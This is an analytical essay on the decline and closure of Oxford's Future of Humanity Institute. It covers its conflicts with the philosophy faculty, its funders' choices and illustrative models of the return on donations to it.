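FHI's senior staff considered several solutions, including one in which Bostrom would stay in charge of research and hand over management to a chief executive. This would have dealt directly with Cotton-Barratt's complaints, and Bostrom might have welcomed it, since he preferred research to meetings. But the plan would have been much easier to carry out in 2018, because after 2020 FHI would have needed the faculty's permission to recruit a chief executive from outside.

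Another idea was to join one of Oxford's colleges. Colleges govern themselves and employ their own staff, so one could have hosted FHI at Oxford without the philosophy faculty. That college would also have become responsible for an institute that a faculty was finding difficult. Ough does not report that any college agreed.

Talks with the physics department went further. Physics is a large department used to managing big grants and research staff on short contracts, so its administrators might have found FHI much less of a burden. The transfer never happened, and FHI's staff suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging it. Sabotage would be the strongest evidence of hostility, because a faculty that merely lacked the capacity to manage FHI should have been glad to see it go. But Ough reports only a suspicion, and the physicists could have had their own doubts about taking over a group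 of philosophers in the middle of a dispute.

FHI could also have left the university, as GovAI did in 2021. Staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford, whose name helped them get meetings with governments. Some would also have struggled to find another post with the same standing. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. That would have been a better time to leave than 2023, because FHI still had most of its people, a large grant and an untarnished reputation.

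A separate Future of Humanity Foundation also existed. Such an outside body can hold donations and hire people when a university will not, but this one does not seem to have become a real alternative. A researcher who worked in FHI's offices from October 2021 until January 2023 never heard anyone there mention it. A company called the Macrostrategy Research Initiative was registered in August 2023, the month Oxford cleared Bostrom, and his website later described him as its principal researcher. Its director had worked at FHI, so at least some people there were probably preparing to work outside the university before the faculty announced its decision on contracts.

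FHI's attempt to get help from above the faculty seems to have backfired. The institute asked Open Philanthropy to tell Oxford's vice-chancellor, the head of the university, that it should have more autonomy. According to FHI's staff, this was poorly received, probably because a rich American donor was asking the vice-chancellor to overrule the faculty responsible for FHI's employees. Giving way would also have encouraged other donors to try the same thing. An approach to the faculty, with an offer to pay for whatever it lacked, might have had a better chance.

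After the closure, Ord organised a pub trip that staff called FHI's wake. In his eulogy he described the institute's death as "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. This is a reasonable reading of the testimony, because FHI's disorganisation might have worn out the patience of even a more flexible faculty, and a better-organised FHI might still have been too large and strange for a philosophy faculty. Bostrom, who was working on a book in an Alpine chalet, told Ough that the end came as a relief.

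My best reading would be

 that bad relations led to the freeze, the freeze emptied the institute, and the suspension took away its last good chance of recovery.

### What a funder could have required in 2018

Open Philanthropy had the most influence over Oxford just before it made its largest award, when neither side had yet become less willing to compromise. It made later payments conditional on recruitment, but this gave the faculty no particular reason to recruit.

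It could have asked for a written agreement with the faculty as well as with FHI. For example, the faculty might have promised to advertise a post within six weeks of a request and to complete each appointment within four months, or explain the delay. Universities rightly resist donors who want to choose their researchers, but these deadlines would have left that choice to the university.

The faculty would have needed more staff to keep such a promise, and the grant could have paid for them. Three administrators at £60,000 a year each, including overheads, would have cost £540,000 over three years, or about 4% of the £13.3 million maximum. If a freeze would waste £4 million, the administrators would have paid for themselves by making one 14 percentage points less likely, without counting the time they saved. They should have worked for the faculty, not for FHI, so that the faculty gained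 something from FHI's growth besides extra work.

A funder could also have insisted on a chief executive or a strong deputy director with authority over staff and relations with the university. Open Philanthropy already knew in 2017 that Bostrom gave junior researchers little guidance. A few conversations with FHI's former administrators would probably have revealed the trouble with the faculty too, because Ó hÉigeartaigh had been dealing with it since 2011. Funders usually interview a grantee's leaders and researchers, but its administrators may know more about whether the host institution will tolerate another 20 staff.

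Slower growth might have helped as much as better management. Spending £13.3 million in three years means £4.4 million a year, more than four times FHI's total budget in early 2017. Over eight years it would have been about £1.7 million a year, which a small faculty could have absorbed more easily. Sandberg concludes from FHI's history that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. But FHI would have hired fewer people before the pandemic, when it could still hire, and a donor who expected dangerous AI soon would not have wanted to wait.

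None of these measures would have saved FHI if the faculty wanted it gone. The funder would have needed a way to move the money. The agreement could have provided that if Oxford stopped FHI from hiring for six months, the unspent part of the grant would go to an independent charity that was ready to employ the same people. Setting up the charity in 2018 would have been cheap, and it could have taken on work that did not suit the university, such as paying software engineers during the pandemic. Staff would have kept their Oxford posts while those were useful. The faculty might also have compromised sooner if it knew FHI could leave, and the funder would not have had to decide in advance whether the faculty or Bostrom was more likely to cause trouble.

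## Evaluations by donors and reviewers, and a worked estimate

Nobody seems to have published a full evaluation of FHI. FHI's largest funder explained its reasoning at length only once, and a donor who compared AI safety organisations reviewed FHI's work for several years. Neither calculated a return, so any estimate of one has to come from a model with several invented numbers.

### What Open Philanthropy expected

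Open Philanthropy set out its case for FHI in March 2017 and also relied on it for its earlier biosecurity grant. When it announced the much larger 2018 award, it listed the work it would pay for but no reservations. For the 2020 doctoral posts, it wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before. Open Philanthropy therefore came to use a case written for about $2 million to support about $20 million in funding.

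Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 grant, considered Bostrom an unusually original thinker and hoped the money would increase his output. He also admired the breadth of FHI's researchers. FHI was working with DeepMind on technical safety, had begun to hire people who knew machine learning, and could use more money immediately. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about AI.

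It made no numerical forecasts in public, but its hopes and doubts were specific enough to check.

| Hope or doubt in 2017 | What followed |
|---|---|
| More money might increase Bostrom's output | He published several papers, but no book until *Deep Utopia* in March 2024 |
| FHI had little experience of policy work | AI governance became its largest team |
| Its expertise in machine learning and biotechnology was limited | Its researchers helped write TruthfulQA and a prominent COVID-19 study |
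| Larger reserves would help it hire | Oxford froze its hiring in 2020 |
| Extra money might achieve proportionately much less | A large part of the 2018 award went unspent |

Open Philanthropy was right that new staff could make up for FHI's technical weaknesses and that returns would diminish. But the main obstacle turned out to be that FHI could not hire junior researchers, not that Bostrom had too little time for them. None of the four reservations Open Philanthropy published concerned Oxford.

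Open Philanthropy also listed questions to ask later, including whom FHI had hired, what those hires and Millett had produced, and how FHI's work with AI companies was going. It does not seem to have published the answers, perhaps because it had nobody to do the work. In 2018, the year of its largest award to FHI, Open Philanthropy was only beginning to build an impact evaluation function. Its 2020 survey of what had influenced people's careers is the closest thing to a retrospective, but it did not compare FHI's results with FHI's cost.

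Open Philanthropy was more cautious with MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda, and in October 2017 it followed with $3.75 million over three years. FHI's first general grant was four times as large as MIRI's. This makes sense if Open Philanthropy doubted whether MIRI's research was useful at all, but was unsure only about how well FHI would use extra money.

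### A donor's yearly comparisons

From 2016, a donor writing under the pseudonym Larks compared organisations that worked on AI safety, to help other people decide where to give. Each year Larks read many papers and compared every organisation's output with its budget. In *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks likened the task to what GiveWell does for global health charities or a securities analyst does for investors.

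FHI did well in the first comparison, in December 2016. It had spent £1.1 million (about $1.4 million) that year, while MIRI had spent $1.75 million. The reviewer named Armstrong and Orseau's paper on interruptible systems as one of the year's five most valuable, and was more confident that FHI's work would prove useful than that MIRI's would. But the reviewer thought MIRI's research was even less likely to happen without MIRI than FHI's was without FHI, and decided to give to both, with somewhat more going to MIRI.

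The same review differs from Open Philanthropy on who did FHI's best work. The reviewer judged that people other than Bostrom, the founder, had done its best work of 2016, and took this as a sign that FHI could grow. Three months later, Open Philanthropy attributed much of FHI's most impactful work to Bostrom. They may both have been right, because Open Philanthropy was thinking mainly of his 2014 book, while the reviewer was judging one year's papers.

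The reviewer also warned donors against looking only at what new staff produce. Productive recruits can hide a decline in what an institute's longer-serving staff achieve, just as a company can hide a decline in its main business by buying a fast-growing one. A donor who saw FHI's list of papers growing after 2017 might have missed that its director was writing fewer of the works that had made it famous.

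FHI then became harder to judge. The reviewer thought its publications impressive and would have considered it a strong candidate for donations in 2017, but FHI asked to be left out of that year's comparison. In 2018 it did not reply to questions about donations. The reviewer concluded that FHI was short of talent rather than money, which weakened the case for giving.

The reviewer still praised individual papers that year, including one by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. They showed that nobody can infer what people want from their behaviour without assuming something about how irrational they are. Someone who eats a whole cake may love cake or lack self-control, and choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. The reviewer was less impressed by Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, which seemed to add little for someone of his ability.

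By the end of 2021 the university had barred FHI from raising money, and FHI could not share its finances. It apparently had enough to last until fundraising resumed, which it expected in the new year. That forecast, the clearest in the series, was wrong because the restrictions continued. The reviewer noted that FHI's silence made it difficult for donors to check what they would be paying for. No comparison seems to have followed for 2022 or 2023, so this outside scrutiny stopped while staff were leaving.

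These reviews are more independent than most of the evidence about FHI, though not completely. The reviewer had once applied for a job there, showed FHI a draft in 2016, and by 2021 had undisclosed conflicts of interest that might have involved any of the organisations. The reviews also concentrated on AI papers and gave little credit for books, training, advice to governments or work on pandemics, all of which FHI's budget also covered. They are good evidence that FHI's AI research compared well with its competitors', but they probably understate what its whole budget bought.

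### What a few years' head start is worth

Suppose FHI brought a field forward by t years, and each of those years is worth V. The gain is:

gain = t × V

V is the extra good from having the field a year earlier, expressed as the amount of money that would do the same good in the donor's next-best cause. The table uses an illustrative V of £10 million a year. It also gives the V needed to cover FHI's cost, based on both the estimated £18 million it spent and the £23.5 million the records show it was awarded.

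| Years brought forward | Gain if V is £10m | V needed to cover £18m | V needed to cover £23.5m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £5m | £36m | £47m |
| 2 | £20m | £9m | £11.8m |
| 5 | £50m | £3.6m | £4.7m |

With these inputs, a six-month head start would be worth less than a third of FHI's spending, a two-year head start slightly more than all of it, and a five-year head start almost three times FHI's spending.

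Open Philanthropy's spending gives some idea of whether £10 million is plausible. In the years after *Superintelligence*, it committed about £15 million a year to AI risk. An extra year of that spending would be worth £10 million more than the same money spent elsewhere if it did about 1.7 times as much good. Many of FHI's donors would have expected a much higher multiple, and people who doubt that AI risk research helps would expect less than one.

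The estimate depends as much on which cost is used as on V. If FHI's funders can claim one year of the book's effect on attention to AI risk, V has to be at least £18 million to cover the cost of the whole institute, but only £0.8 million to cover the cost of the book.

The formula treats every year as equally valuable, but the value of a head start depends on how the field grows. Suppose a field does 1 unit of useful work in its first year and doubles its output every year, but its work stops mattering after a fixed date. If it starts five years before that date, it does 31 units (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16). Starting a year earlier adds 32 units, for a total of 63, because all the later growth happens a year sooner too.

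This only works if the field's growth depends on its age. If outside events such as ChatGPT determine how many people work on AI risk, the field reaches the same size on the same date whenever it started, and the extra year may add only 1 unit. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Starting early meant that experienced researchers could train newcomers in 2023, but most of that year's growth would have happened without them. The field may have been two years further along in 2015 because of FHI, but only a few months further along in 2023.

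### When the sign decides the total

The timing model assumes that earlier attention to AI was good. If there is a probability p that FHI's influence was good and worth G, and otherwise it did harm costing H, its expected value is:

expected value = pG − (1 − p)H

This is positive only if p is greater than H / (G + H). So p has to be above one half if the possible harm is as large as the possible good, and above two thirds if the harm would be twice as large.

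A donor also has to cover the cost C, which raises the threshold to (H + C) / (G + H). For example, if G and H are both £100 million and C is £18 million, p has to be above 59%. If H is £200 million instead, p has to be above 73%. These values of G and H are again illustrative. When they are much larger than C, C hardly affects the threshold.

*Superintelligence* could outweigh everything else in this calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that the book did either £500 million of good or £500 million of harm, and that the rest of FHI's work was worth £30 million. If good and harm are equally likely, the book's expected value is zero and FHI's total is £30 million. If the probability of good is 55%, the book adds £50 million and the total rises to £80 million. If it is 47%, the book subtracts £30 million and the total is zero. Nobody knows enough about the founding of OpenAI or its effect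 on safety to choose between these probabilities.

More research on FHI's papers, alumni or policy work could change the £30 million figure, perhaps by a factor of two, but that would matter less than changing p by a few percentage points. The value of FHI's other work might also not be independent of the book's. If drawing attention to powerful AI mostly encouraged people to build it, FHI may also have done harm by training people who later worked for AI companies.

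Donors could have seen this problem early. Before its first grant to FHI, Open Philanthropy warned that in this cause it would be easy "to do harm while trying to do good". Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of publicity that leads to inaccurate media stories, which could lead to premature or counterproductive regulation. Open Philanthropy thought efforts to publicise the risks had already contributed to such stories. Yet in its case for FHI a year later, it counted the attention *Superintelligence* had attracted as a strength and did not list harm from publicity among its reservations.

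The reviewer who compared AI safety charities had a similar worry in 2016, and thought that taking AI policy to the general public probably did more harm than good. Both saw that attention could do harm, but couldn't predict which kind of harm would matter most. They worried about angering AI researchers or regulating them badly, whereas many people now consider a race between laboratories a more serious danger.

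### Early money against late money

FHI's early funders provided about £4.4 million of its recorded income, and awards made from 2017 onwards totalled about £16.3 million. The remaining £2.8 million, mostly from the Future of Life Institute and the European Research Council, arrived in between. The central estimate of FHI's spending implies that it used about £10.5 million of the awards from 2017 onwards and could not use the other £5.8 million.

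The early money paid for *Superintelligence*, most of the new concepts and the first conferences. The late money paid for most of the governance programme, the research scholars and the work on COVID-19. For illustration, suppose the book did either £17 million of good or £17 million of harm, the other early work was worth £5 million, and the late work was worth £16 million. A return of 1 means the money did as much good as it would have done elsewhere.

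| Chance that the book did good | Expected value of early work | Return on the £4.4m | Return on the £10.5m used later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £22m | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 60% | £8.4m | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | £5m | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 40% | £1.6m | 0.4 | 1.5 |

If the book certainly did good, the early money did more than three times as much good per pound as the late money. With these numbers, the early money remains the better investment as long as p is above about 55%. Below that, the late money is better, even though nothing FHI did with it was as famous. People who praise the early donors for achieving so much with so little are therefore judging that the book did good, perhaps without noticing. The last column stays the same only because the example assumes the late work had no risk of doing harm, which favours the late money.

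The return on the late awards also depends on what happened to the £5.8 million that FHI did not use. At a 5% annual discount rate, a five-year delay in returning it would have cost the donor about £1.3 million, valued at the time of the award.

The last column below shows the net result of giving FHI another £1 million during the freeze, assuming FHI could have used only 10% of the gift, at a return of 1.5.

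| What happened to unspent money | Cost of late awards | Return on late awards | Net result of another £1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned at once | £10.5m | 1.5 | £50,000 gain |
| Returned after five years | £11.8m | 1.4 | £145,000 loss |
| Stranded | £16.3m | 1.0 | £850,000 loss |

On these assumptions, the awards from 2017 onwards still look worthwhile if the unspent money was returned, even late, but they only just matched the donor's next-best cause if it was never returned. The result for the extra £1 million depends much more on whether the money was returned, because FHI could have used so little of it. Asking Oxford for a written promise to return whatever FHI could not spend would have been more useful to a donor in 2021 than finding out whether FHI's past research had been excellent.

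### Research lost to the freeze

FHI also lost researchers because of the hiring freeze, and its headcount gives a rough idea of how many. It had about 40 staff at its peak. Nine of its researchers worked on AI governance and left with GovAI in 2021, but they continued the same research elsewhere, so they should not count as lost, which leaves about 31.

By June 2022 the headcount was back to its 2017 level. FHI had grown by one third in 2016, according to its *Annual Review 2016*, and was spending about £1 million a year by early 2017. At £60,000 per person, that would pay for about 17 people. Ten staff seems a reasonable guess for the final months.

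If FHI had kept 31 people from the end of 2020 until it closed in April 2024, they would have worked about 102 staff-years (31 × 3.3). If staff numbers instead fell steadily from 31 to 17 over eighteen months, and then to ten, the total was about 60, or 42 fewer. If three quarters of the staff did research and the rest ran the institute, FHI lost about 32 staff-years of research.

This estimate could be off by a factor of two or more in either direction. Without the freeze, FHI might still have shrunk to 25 people, because many contracts were ending and the pandemic made recruitment difficult. In that case, with slightly higher guesses for the later headcounts, the loss would be about 15 research years. If FHI would have grown to 50 people by 2024 and the actual decline was steeper than assumed, the loss would be about 65 research years.

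The unspent money offers a weak check on the estimate of 42 staff-years. At £100,000 per staff-year, including overheads, they would have cost £4.2 million, reasonably close to the £5.8 million that FHI is assumed to have left unspent. Both figures are guesses, but a large gap between them would have suggested that one was badly wrong.

Some of the research that FHI lost may have been done elsewhere. Most of the people who left kept working, often on the same subjects, and people whom FHI could not hire found other jobs. If four fifths of the missing research happened elsewhere and was just as good, the world lost only about six years of it, and the freeze did more damage to FHI than to its field. But the estimate is based on headcount, so it leaves out the value of having these people in one building, where someone who studied pandemics could argue over lunch with someone who studied AI.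 Sandberg thought that this mattered a great deal.

### The bias of studying a famous institute

Few people would try to estimate FHI's return if Bostrom's book had been obscure, so even an accurate estimate for FHI is a poor guide to what a donor should expect from the next institute of its kind.

Suppose donors give 100 new institutes £5 million each. Five of them produce work worth £100 million each, and the others produce nothing of value. The donors have spent £500 million and got £500 million of value, a return of 1. Someone who studies only one of the five successes will find a return of 20 and may conclude that funding such institutes is a great bargain.

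This mistake is easy to make in hits-based giving. Karnofsky's list of famous hits leaves out the failures, as he acknowledged, so it cannot show whether the successes justified the cost of both.

Fame can also distort the estimate for FHI. Suppose ten institutes each have a true return of 2, and evaluators' estimates are typically too high or too low by 1. The institute that looks best will have an average estimated return of about 3.5, purely through luck. This is the winner's curse that FHI researchers used to explain why harmful projects go ahead. An evaluator who picked FHI because it seemed unusually successful should therefore revise the estimate downwards, and by more if the evidence is poor.

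The model cannot determine p or V either. A donor who counts all future generations may set V thousands of times higher than one who cares only about people alive today, and would also consider the possible harm thousands of times worse. The threshold for p would then stay the same, but the stakes would be much larger. More careful accounting would not make these two donors agree on what FHI was worth.

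Comparing FHI with other institutes would help donors more than refining the arithmetic about FHI alone. James Martin's gift of more than £70 million also helped start other research institutes at Oxford, so a comparison group already exists. According to Sandberg, those institutes worked on more specific topics, while FHI looked for long-term, overarching ones. FHI received about £2.5 million from Martin's school. Tracing what each of the other institutes spent and achieved over the same years could show donors how often such a gift produces a major success, and whether the lesser-known institutes did more good than their obscurity suggests.
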